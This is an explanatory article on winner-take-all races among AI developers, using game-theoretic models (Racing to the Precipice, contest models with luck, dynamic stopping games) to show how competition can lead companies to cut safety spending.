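# Winner-take-all races among AI developers and their effect on investment in safety

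## What is a winner-take-all race, and why does it bear on safety?

A winner-take-all race is a contest in which the first to finish gets all or nearly all of the reward. Economists developed the idea to study firms that chase the same patent, and since the 2010s researchers have applied it to companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. Making an AI system safe takes effort that a company could otherwise use to finish sooner. If finishing first is worth a great deal and finishing second is worth little, each company has a reason to spend less on safety than it would without rivals. It may even spend less than it would like to, and less than the companies would all agree to spend if they could enforce an agreement.

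### Prize, players and winner

*An Introduction to Contests* (Beviá and Corchón, 2024) defines a contest as several players competing for a prize by spending resources such as effort or money. A rule called the contest success function determines each player's chance of winning, which rises with the player's own spending and falls with its rivals' spending. A player who spends c and has probability p of winning a prize worth V has an expected payoff of p × V − c.

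A contest's decisiveness is how strongly a lead in performance affects the chance of winning. When decisiveness is high, a small lead makes victory almost certain, and when it is low, the outcome depends mostly on luck.

In the basic model the loser gets nothing, but in many markets the loser still earns something. The second-largest airline on a route, for example, still sells tickets. If the loser receives W, the expected payoff is p × V + (1 − p) × W − c, which rearranges to W + p × (V − W) − c. The player receives W whether it wins or loses, so the prize it competes for is only the difference, V − W. If V is 100 and W is zero, raising the chance of winning by ten percentage points is worth 10. If W is 80, the same increase is worth 2, and a player would give up much less to get it.

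Winner-take-all is one end of a scale. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the looser phrase "winner takes more", and its argument needs only that each place in the ranking is worth less than the one above it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) notes that participants in earlier laboratory work often took greater risks when a contest was more winner-take-all.

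### What safety work costs

Safety work draws on the same compute (the processors that train and run AI models), staff and time as a developer's other work. Processors testing a model for dangerous behaviour can't train its successor at the same time, and an engineer who spends a month finding out why a model misbehaves can't spend that month making it more capable. Delaying a release until test results are in also gives rivals more time. Askell and colleagues add that a safer product can be slower, like a self-driving car with a speed limit, and that a careful company may refuse to build some lucrative products. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a 2026 paper mainly about rivalry between states, assumes that building advanced AI without regard for safety is both faster and easier.

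The trade-off is only partial, though. Getting a model to do what its user asked makes it both safer and a better product. Buyers may pay more for a system they can rely on, and a public failure damages a company's reputation. Askell and colleagues accept all this. They allow that a dollar spent on safety may speed up development, and assume only that it does so less than a dollar spent elsewhere.

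A company with no rival funds safety until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. A race raises the return on speed, so the company reaches that point sooner and spends less on safety. On this reasoning, the safety work most at risk is work that no customer notices, such as testing for rare but severe failures. Customers notice little safety work of any kind, because few of them can judge how safe a complex model is. Even the developer's own engineers may find this hard to measure.

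The money that depends on speed has grown a good deal since 2019. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions, and Mills described pressure on both to justify those valuations with ever better models.

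### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

In an example with invented numbers, developers A and B compete for a reward of 100, and the loser gets nothing. Each chooses to work carefully or fast. A system's safety level is the chance that it causes no disaster, which is 90% if its developer works carefully and 60% if its developer works fast. A disaster destroys the reward. If both developers make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one goes fast, that one wins nine times out of ten. Each developer's expected payoff is its chance of winning, times its safety level, times 100.

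| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 9, B gets 54 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 54, B gets 9 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

If B is careful, A gets 45 by being careful and 54 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 9 by being careful and 30 by going fast. A gets more by going fast in both cases, and B can reason the same way. Both therefore go fast and expect 30 each, although each could have had 45 if both had been careful.

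This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only its own choice, but it is bad for everyone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both keep silent than if both confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits the game's discovery to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who ran an experiment with it at the Rand Corporation in 1950. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when a player's payoff is highest for defecting alone, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. Here those payoffs are 54, 45, 30, and 9.

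The dilemma depends on how little the loser receives. If the loser receives 60, provided that the winner's system causes no disaster, and nothing else changes, then A expects 72 from being careful against a careful rival and about 59 from going fast, so it no longer gains by going fast. Against a fast rival, A still does better by going fast, expecting 48 rather than about 41. The game now has two equilibria, one where both developers are careful and one where both go fast, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. With these numbers, A does better by being careful if it thinks there is more than about a 34% chance that B will be. The game changes from a dilemma to one with two equilibria when the loser's payoff reaches 25. Above 87.5, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does.

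Askell and colleagues work with the general form of this table and draw from it five things that make a developer more willing to be careful:

- more confidence that the rival will be careful too
- a better outcome when both are careful
- a smaller loss from being the only careful one
- a smaller gain from being the only fast one
- a worse outcome when both go fast

A reward for the runner-up works mostly through the third and fourth. Companies can be careful in this sense and still compete, since they can hold to a level of safety and compete on everything else.

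They also list several things that a table of this sort leaves out. Developers can take varying degrees of care. A developer may cut safety unintentionally because it failed to foresee the effects of low investment, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept its word. Real developers also interact repeatedly, which helps because each can reward or punish what the other did last time. A one-off game is therefore probably too pessimistic, at least while development is slow enough for developers to react.

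### Harm to others

The example includes only two developers, and they still invest too little in safety. With no one else involved, the shortfall comes from the first reason, the prize for being first. The second reason applies even to a developer with no rival.

Suppose a single developer is certain to win the 100, and careful work costs it 40 more than fast work. It expects 90 − 40 = 50 from being careful and 60 from going fast, so it goes fast. If a disaster would also do 200 worth of damage to the public, going fast raises the expected damage from 20 to 80. Including that damage, careful work is worth 30 and fast work is worth −20, but the developer considers only its own payoff. Economists call the uncounted damage a negative externality. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and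 other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. With AI, they add, the damage could be more than any company or insurer could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would make the developer account for only part of it.

Developers can also disregard benefits to others. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that a company gains when its competitors improve their security but would rather not pay for such improvements itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, from November 2026, formally separates the two reasons by splitting the pressure to race into a contest part, an externality part and a third part, discounting, which is the preference for a reward now over the same reward later. Like the externality, discounting would hurry even a developer that had no rivals.

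Many industries have both problems and do not sacrifice safety to speed. Drug companies, for example, gain enormously from reaching the market early but are still cautious. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have made safety failures expensive for the company that causes them. Grey and Segerie stress approval before sale, which holds every rival to the same tests. In 2025 they judged that AI largely lacked such checks. Mills also reported a less worried view, shared by President Trump, that the prospect of civil or criminal liability will keep AI companies careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, an October 2026 paper on catastrophic risk, treats the race as a real concern but holds that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can each change the result. The table supports the claim that the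 result can change, since a modest change in its payoffs was enough to remove the dilemma.

### From patent races to AI

The mathematics of winner-take-all races predates the worry about AI. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms that each make one investment in research. Each firm's completion date is random, and the first to finish takes the whole reward. Investing more gives a firm a higher rate of discovery. A firm's chance of finishing first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates, so each of four firms with equal rates has a one in four chance.

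Loury found that when more firms join a race, each spends less, yet the first discovery still comes sooner. He also found two kinds of waste. Firms duplicate each other's work because none accounts for how its spending affects the others' chances, and too many firms enter. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, showed that competition in research can make research "excessively fast" and push innovation past the level that is best for society.

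They paired that excess speed with too little risk-taking, meaning too few bets on uncertain lines of research. This sounds like the opposite of the fear about AI, but the risk they had in mind did not include danger to the public.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) objected that models like Loury's hardly describe a race, because past research doesn't improve a firm's present chances, so no firm can ever be ahead. When they let experience accumulate and allowed a trailing firm to jump into the lead, firms that were nearly level competed hard, but once one was far enough ahead, the others gave up.

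None of these models includes the possibility that the winning invention harms the winner. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman added that possibility in the 2010s. Askell and two colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, then combined these ideas and applied them to AI companies. OpenAI warned in its announcement, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), that competitive pressure could cause AI companies to under-invest in safety.

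Their paper assumes that being first is valuable, but they acknowledge that it may not be worth much. A later company can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for the rules to settle, and some economists think that latecomers often do better. They describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also doubt that the race has to end. AI development could be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which the pressure for speed lasts as long as the leading companies are close together.

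Much therefore depends on details that the definition leaves open. A and B went fast even though a disaster would have cost them their own reward, but they had only two levels of safety to choose from, and they might not cut as deeply if they could pick any level. They also started even, whereas a developer that is behind might gamble more or give up. If a disaster would ruin the loser along with the winner, both have a reason to slow down, but it is unclear whether that reason is strong enough. It is also unclear whether a third or a tenth competitor makes matters worse. The remaining questions are empirical: how well second place pays in the AI industry, and whether any company has cut its safety work because a rival was close.

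## Why would a developer cut safety if a disaster would destroy its own prize?

A developer's cut in safety puts its prize at risk only if it wins. If a rival wins, the rival's safety level determines whether there is a disaster, and the loser's precautions make no difference. A developer that expects to win one race in five therefore faces the added risk to its prize only one time in five, while the cut lets it overtake any rival that was only just ahead. Fear of destroying its own prize limits how much a developer cuts safety but doesn't prevent the cut, even when it can choose any level of safety instead of the two that A and B had.

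In *Racing to the Precipice*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how far a developer would cut safety. Their model is simple enough to solve by hand, and the answer depends on what developers know about each other.

### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, n developers race to build the first advanced AI. Each has a capability x, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value in that range equally likely. Each then picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. A developer's score is x − s, and the highest score wins.

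Any increase in safety thus reduces speed by the same amount, and a developer that takes every precaution loses one point. How much that matters depends on µ. If µ is 10, one point is a tenth of the range of capabilities, and the outcome of the race depends mostly on talent and resources. If µ is 0.5, the least capable developer can beat the most capable one by taking no precautions while the other takes them all.

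In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, and every developer gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins without a disaster, the developer gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, a number between 0 and 1. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that a developer with enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's success as 40% as bad as a disaster. The difference between winning and losing to a rival is e, so enmity is also the size of the prize. At enmity 1, the loser gets nothing and the race is fully winner-take-all. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmity above 1, which would describe a developer that preferred a disaster to a rival's success.

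It is a strong assumption that every developer gets nothing after a disaster, but it doesn't require human extinction. Bova and colleagues point out that a lesser disaster would also leave developers with nothing if governments responded by banning the technology altogether.

### Nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose first that no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this position, because they knew what money and staff they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

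Because the n developers are identical, they all choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. To find s, suppose one developer lowers its own level by a tiny amount, ε.

The cut raises the developer's score by ε, which changes the result only if the best rival was ahead by less than ε. If capabilities are spread evenly over a range of length µ, the chance of that is ε/µ. Winning instead of losing raises the developer's expected payoff from (1 − e)s to s, a gain of es, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × es/µ.

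Against this, the developer becomes likelier by ε to cause a disaster in the races it would have won anyway. Those are 1/n of all races, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

es/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least as large as en, the formula gives 1 or more, and every developer takes every precaution. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

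Adding a rival doesn't change the gain from a small cut in safety, but it reduces the expected loss, because each developer is less likely to win and so worries less about what its own system would do. The gain does depend on s, because winning is worth less when the winner's system will probably fail. As everyone's safety falls, the temptation to cut it further also falls, and at µ/(en) a further cut is no longer worthwhile. A developer's stake in its own prize therefore stops safety from falling to zero, except in the extreme case where µ is zero and precautions alone decide who wins.

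In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with no rivals would gain nothing by cutting safety and would choose full safety, so all the danger comes from competition. Because the model counts only the developers' own losses, any disregard for harm to the public would add to that danger.

### Developers know only their own capability

A developer that knows its own capability x but not its rivals' can adjust its safety to its chances. It wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. The equilibrium is then

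s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. Safety rises in proportion to capability, and weaker developers choose less of it.

The same weighing of gain and loss produces this formula. Suppose every developer's safety level is k times its capability. A developer with capability x then has a score of (1 − k)x, so cutting safety by ε raises its score as much as an extra ε/(1 − k) of capability would. This raises its chance of winning by the proportion (n − 1)/x × ε/(1 − k). The rivals it newly beats are about as capable and about as safe as it is, so beating one is worth e × kx. For every race it would have won anyway, the gain is the product of these two quantities, ε × ek(n − 1)/(1 − k), and the loss is ε. The gain and loss are equal when ek(n − 1) = 1 − k, which gives k = 1/(en − e + 1).

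With two developers and enmity 1, k is one half, so a developer with capability 1.8 chooses a safety level of 90%, and one with capability 0.5 chooses 25%. The weak developer will probably lose whatever it does, so the danger of ruining its own victory has little effect on its choice. But it sometimes wins because its rival is even weaker, and a disaster is most likely in those cases.

### Everyone's capability is public

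If all capabilities are public, only the leader and the developer just behind it affect the result. Suppose the leader's safety level is s. To overtake, the second developer has to make up the capability gap by being less safe than the leader, so its own safety level can be at most s − gap. If it does this and wins, it expects s − gap. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It is indifferent between the two when

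s − gap = (1 − e)s, which gives s = gap/e.

The leader sets its safety level at gap/e, or at full safety if the gap is at least as large as e. A higher level would lose it the race, because the second developer would then gain by overtaking, while a lower one would add risk with no benefit. With enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.25, for example, the leader's safety level is 50%. The second developer could win only by cutting its own safety to 25%, which is worth 0.25 to it. That is no more than it gets by letting the leader win, which is worth half of 50%, also 0.25.

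The leader's safety level therefore depends on how far it is ahead of its closest rival, even if that rival never wins. However capable the leader is, it takes no precautions when a rival is equally capable and every precaution when it is far ahead.

### What the three cases add up to

Suppose there are two developers, with enmity 1 and µ = 2. If neither knows any capabilities, each chooses a safety level of s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, and there is no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/2. The more capable developer has an average capability of 4/3, so its average safety level is 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3. If both capabilities are public, the leader is fully safe only when it is ahead by at least 1, which happens in a quarter of races. The average risk across all races is then 5/12.

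With five developers the risks are much higher, and what the developers know hardly matters:

| What developers know | Risk with two developers | Risk with five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, adding developers can make the race more dangerous because it narrows the gap between the top two. That gap averages 2/3 of a point with two developers and 1/3 with five, and with five it reaches a full point in only one race in 32. But if µ is large and developers know only their own capability, adding rivals makes the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak developer that gambled by cutting safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching advanced AI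 has a negative expected value.

In all these cases the most capable developer wins, as it would have if everyone had taken every precaution, so the cuts in safety only raise the chance of disaster. Before capabilities become known, each of two developers would expect a payoff of 0.5 from a race in which both were fully safe, but in the public case each expects 0.29. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that each developer chooses a level of safety from a continuous range instead of choosing between two options.

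Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that risk rises down each column of the table. They call this an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from true information. Complete ignorance is the safest case, or ties for safest, throughout their model, but whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on enmity and on µ.

With two developers, enmity 1 and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3% when capabilities are private and 9.7% when they are public. The risk is lower with private capabilities because danger then arises only if both developers have a capability below 2, which happens one time in 25, whereas with public capabilities it arises whenever the two are within a point of each other, which happens about one time in five. With enmity and µ both at 0.5, private knowledge is riskier, at 78% compared with 67% for public knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that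 developers share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep it to themselves otherwise. They add that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement would need.

In the abstract of the paper's journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) wrote that its practical lessons depend on the results holding in more realistic models.

### Adding luck

The assumption that the highest score always wins has drawn the most direct challenge. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call it a strong assumption because it amounts to perfect knowledge of how research will turn out. Their version of the model has only two competitors and makes the outcome depend partly on luck, but keeps the rest unchanged.

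The competitors in the model are states that want a new military technology. But the basic payoffs don't depend on the competitors being states, and an earlier version of the work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, just calls them "actors".

If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first competitor wins with probability

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)).

Here m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each competitor has an equal chance of winning whatever its score. As m grows, the probability that the higher score wins approaches certainty, and the equilibrium approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and everybody can see what it takes to succeed, and low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works.

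The effect on safety is easiest to see for two developers that are exactly level and know it. A cut of ε then raises the chance of winning by ε × m/4. Winning is worth es more than losing, and the cut does harm in the half of races that the developer would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at s = 2/(me). With enmity at 0.9 this gives:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.2 | Safety level of two level developers |
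|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 100% |
| 5 | 73% | 44% |
| 10 | 88% | 22% |
| 20 | 98% | 11% |

If luck plays no part in the race, equally capable developers take no precautions at all. With enough luck they take every precaution, and the amount needed is smaller than one might think. With enmity at 1 and luck at m = 2, a developer could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 88% by abandoning safety altogether, yet it has no reason to cut safety even slightly. The bleakest result in *Racing to the Precipice*, that developers take no precautions, therefore requires a race in which a tiny lead is nearly sure to win.

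Luck also raises safety levels when the developers are unequal. With enmity 1 and a gap of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 50% and the trailing developer's is zero in the model without luck. With luck at m = 5, the levels are 64% and 29%. The overall risk of disaster falls only from 50% to 47%, though, because the trailing developer is still less safe and now wins 31% of the time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that when capabilities are unknown or private, risk rises with decisiveness (m) wherever there is any risk. For public capabilities, they proved only that risk is higher when m is extremely large than when it is close to zero. In their simulations of that case, risk rose steeply with m, then fell slightly once m passed about 20.

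### Is it safer for rivals to know where they stand?

Luck also weakens the case for secrecy. When capabilities become public, some competitors learn that they are far apart and ease off, while others learn that they are close and cut safety sharply. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (m). In an example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. At m = 6, a developer with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

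The effect of a little luck depends on how close the final scores are. When capabilities are public and luck plays no part, the race ends in a dead heat, with the leader just safe enough that the second developer can't profitably pass it. A little luck then matters a great deal because a small cut in safety no longer guarantees a win, so both developers raise their safety quickly as m falls. When capabilities are private, the winner is usually well ahead, and much of the danger comes from weak competitors that gamble. A little luck barely changes their odds, so they keep gambling.

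The crossing point at 6 applies to one pair of values, µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9. With these values, the formulas without luck give almost exactly the same risk, 49%, for private and public knowledge. That isolates the effect of luck, but it gives little indication of where the crossing point would fall in a race where the two cases start far apart. Nobody in this debate has measured m for AI, either. A company that scales up a known method is probably in a more decisive race than one that is waiting for a new idea, and the leading companies do both.

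Knowing a rival's capability adds danger when the rival is close and a small lead reliably wins the race. In most other conditions it reduces danger, at least compared with each developer knowing only its own capability. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as that private knowledge, however much luck affects the outcome, but a company that tests its own models cannot choose ignorance.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with history. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Secrecy had made the United States race because it wrongly thought it was behind. Their opposite case is the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, when a close rival's public demonstration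 caused the United States to hurry its own delayed programme.

The paper's example for decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government spent heavily and put less weight on safety. The paper offers its cases as illustrations, and they aren't strong enough to be more than that. In the case of the bomb, a war had intervened, which could also explain the change. In the missile and satellite cases, "risk" mostly means a faster build-up, with no measure of how careful anyone was.

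### When the loser's system is dangerous too

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. This suits a race decided by a single launch, but it fits less well if every developer tests and releases powerful systems along the way, because a developer that finishes second may already have done many dangerous things.

Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also solved a version in which both competitors' precautions count. The safety of the whole race is γ times the winner's safety level plus 1 − γ times the loser's. γ ranges from 0.5, where the two count equally, to 1, where only the winner's counts, as before. In every case they examined, risk rises as the loser's safety level gets more weight.

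They trace this to a public-good effect and a selection effect. A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, so people tend to pay too little. If γ is 0.5, a developer that wins gets only half the benefit of its precautions, because the other half of the outcome depends on its rival. If it loses, its precautions help secure the rival's success, which it hardly values when enmity is high. The developer takes fewer precautions because it bears the full loss of speed but gets only part of the benefit.

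When no developer knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, this effect multiplies each developer's safety level by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e). If enmity (e) is 0.9 and shares are equal (γ = 0.5), the multiplier is 0.55. With µ = 1.44 and no luck, the safety level then falls from 80% to 44%, and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 56%.

The selection effect concerns which developers cut safety. When enmity is below 1 and the loser's precautions count, a weak developer has a reason to be careful, because it will probably lose and would rather see its rival succeed than have both get nothing. The riskiest developers are now the moderately capable ones, whose low safety does more damage because they win more often than weak ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues derive this for private capabilities. In their simulations of public capabilities, a related problem arises because the likely loser is usually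 the less safe of the two and its choices now matter more.

This version probably understates the danger, because the two shares always add up to one and so a second dangerous system never adds a second chance of disaster. If two systems failed independently and each had a safety level of 80%, the chance that neither caused a disaster would be 64%, even before either developer cut safety.

Enmity makes each of these problems worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that it can be high because the competitors are old enemies or because losing would greatly harm them. But states don't usually take wild risks to be first with a slightly better tank, even against a bitter rival. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations with public capabilities, levels of enmity that would otherwise be fairly harmless make a race very dangerous when decisiveness is high and responsibility for safety is shared.

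They also drop the assumption that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. A competitor that minds disasters less takes fewer precautions, and its more careful rival then takes fewer as well. They have democracies and autocracies in mind, but the same logic would apply to a cautious company with a reckless competitor.

The model still assumes that there are only two competitors, that their budgets are fixed, and that neither can stay out of the race. It also assumes that decisiveness is fixed and that both sides know what it is. If they don't know it, according to the paper, a competitor might cut safety merely because it thinks its rival believes the race to be decisive. Giving in to hype about rapid and certain progress may also increase risk needlessly if the hype is unfounded.

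### Rivals who watch and respond

In both models, developers choose a safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which adds a delay before rivals can see a company's internal capabilities, describes earlier work on AI races as static games of this kind. This limitation matters for the argument about information because, if developers can't react to what they see, knowing more about a rival can tempt one to race but can never help both to stop.

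In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make this point about Armstrong and colleagues' model and study a race that unfolds over time. Each of two firms keeps advancing until it irrevocably decides to stop, and the danger of a disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point. A firm is willing to stop there because it knows its rival will see this and, with nobody left to chase, will want to stop too. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium.

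Even in this model, more openness does not always help. If each firm is moderately confident that the other is rational and would stop under the right conditions, faster news means a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. If both wait, neither makes the early stop that would have been best for them. An early stop becomes stable again only when news travels faster still. The model also involves a different kind of information, since Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch for a decision to stop, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues' competitors learn each other's capability before they choose. A company could in principle make its decision to stop visible while keeping its capability secret.

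Companies also partly control what their rivals learn. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it started a project to help defenders fix them. The announcement was a safety warning, but competitors could also read it as news that Anthropic had built a model able to find such flaws. OpenAI soon expanded its own cybersecurity access programme, though Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, concedes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Ding finds a clearer response in mathematics, where OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This is evidence that news of progress speeds rivals up, but not that they cut safety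 to go faster.

In Ding's model, a developer has proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing lets defenders act, which lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt every developer. The warning also gives a rival a reason not to rush, because it shows that the danger is real. But the rival infers that the developer is probably well advanced, which gives it a reason to rush if it can still catch up, as Ding assumes it can. If the lead were too large to close, the same news would discourage the rival, much as a wide gap does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

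Being chased by a rival hurts an advanced developer more than a less advanced one, so advanced developers keep quiet more often. In an example with invented numbers, 18% of advanced developers with such proof publish it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Overall, the warnings still make an accident slightly less likely. When Ding raises the outside reward for reporting far enough, the rival speeds up after every warning, and an accident becomes more likely than if nobody could publish warnings.

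Ding proves that when there is no outside reward, voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident. The developer would suffer from the accident too, so it stays silent whenever the rival's speeding up in response would add more danger than defenders could remove. Here the developer's stake in avoiding disaster protects everyone, though it also keeps some true warnings from being published. A confidential channel lets the developer share many of these warnings with defenders. In the example where the rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings, adding this channel lowers that figure to 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

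## What is the best strategy for a developer that is behind?

A developer that has fallen behind can cut safety to try to catch up, give up, hold back until it understands the technology better, copy the leader, or accept limits on its work in return for some of the leader's knowledge. *Racing to the Precipice* uses a model in which developers choose only how safe to be, and the weaker ones often choose to be less safe. When the other options are included, the best choice depends on how far behind the developer is, how much second place is worth, and whether the developer still has a chance of taking the lead.

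### When haste pays

In an example with invented numbers, two developers compete for a prize of 100. The loser gets nothing, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. The winner's system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster if the winner worked carefully and a 30% chance if it worked hastily. If the leader is careful, the trailing developer wins 10% of the time by being careful and 30% by being hasty. If the trailing developer is hasty, the leader wins 70% of the time by being careful and 80% by being hasty.

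| Position | Payoff from careful work | Payoff from hasty work |
|---|---|---|
| Behind | 10% × 98% × 100 = 9.8 | 30% × 70% × 100 = 21 |
| Ahead | 70% × 98% × 100 = 68.6 | 80% × 70% × 100 = 56 |

The trailing developer more than doubles its expected payoff by being hasty, while the leader does better by being careful. Haste lowers the chance that a winner keeps its prize from 98% to 70%, so a developer gains from haste only if its chance of winning rises by a factor of more than 1.4. Haste triples the trailing developer's chance of winning but raises the leader's by only a seventh. A developer with more than about a 71% chance of winning by careful work can't gain from haste, because even certain victory wouldn't make up for the added risk.

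The result is a Nash equilibrium in which the leader is careful and its rival is hasty. The risk of disaster is 10.4%, compared with 2% if both were careful. The trailing developer wins only three races in ten but accounts for 9 of the 10.4 percentage points. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in a model of two states and calls it "Subversion". The leading state pauses because it fears a disaster and expects to win anyway, while the trailing state races because it sees a small chance of overtaking.

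### What second place has to pay

Now suppose that the loser receives v, provided that the winner's system causes no disaster, and that the leader is careful. The trailing developer's two payoffs become:

- careful: 9.8 + 90% × 98% × v
- hasty: 21 + 70% × 98% × v

A developer that is behind finishes second, and collects the second-place prize v, more often if it works carefully. This advantage is worth 0.196 × v, which exceeds the 11.2 that haste adds in the race for first place when v is above about 57.

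Second place therefore has to be worth more than half as much as first, and it has value only if the leader's system is safe. If the leader's system had a 30% chance of causing a disaster and the odds of winning stayed the same, v would have to exceed 80. A trailing developer that distrusts the leader's safety work has less reason to be careful itself.

A company can earn the second prize by waiting for the leader to succeed and then copying the product. Cheaper copying makes v larger and reduces what the leader gains by being first. In a model by the economist Billette de Villemeur and co-authors, firms can either innovate or imitate, and a high enough cost of imitation can make them rush to be first when they might otherwise have waited for each other.

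When copying is hard and the winner's advantage is large, the prospect of coming second leaves little value in waiting (*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

### When a developer gives up

So far we have assumed that the trailing developer can stay in the race at no cost. Suppose instead that staying in costs 5, and that a developer far behind would win 1% of the time by careful work and 3% by hasty work. Haste still triples its chances, but the expected payoff is only 2.1, which is less than the cost of staying in, so the developer quits if there is no second prize. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

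Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, uses a running race to explain why a competitor who is far behind may give up. Running hurts, and it hurts more at higher speed. A runner who starts well behind may decide that the effort is futile, because the leader could credibly outdo any effort the runner might reasonably make. The leader can then win without running especially fast.

Even a very small lead can make a rival quit. In one of the models by Fudenberg and colleagues, two firms do research at the same fixed speed, but one starts slightly earlier. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with its experience. Research is profitable for one firm alone, but not if both continue to the end. The later starter quits immediately, however short the head start, even though it could still get lucky and win if it continued.

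If both firms stayed in the race, the early starter would be the first to have enough experience to expect a profit even if its rival never left. From then on it would certainly stay, and the later starter, still expecting a loss, would have to leave. The later starter can foresee this, so it has no reason to pay for research up to that point.

This result holds only if the trailing firm can't leapfrog, that is, become more likely to win than the leader. A firm that can never leapfrog quits even when it is almost as likely to win as the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways leapfrogging becomes possible.

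If research has two stages, a trailing firm can overtake the leader by making a lucky breakthrough and completing the first stage before the leader does. It then becomes the favourite, and the former leader may quit.

The other is a delay in learning what a rival has done. Suppose that in each period a firm can move ahead by one step or, at more than twice the cost, by two, and that it sees its rival's move only after making its own. A firm two or more steps behind quits. A firm one step behind may take two steps, hoping that the leader has taken only one.

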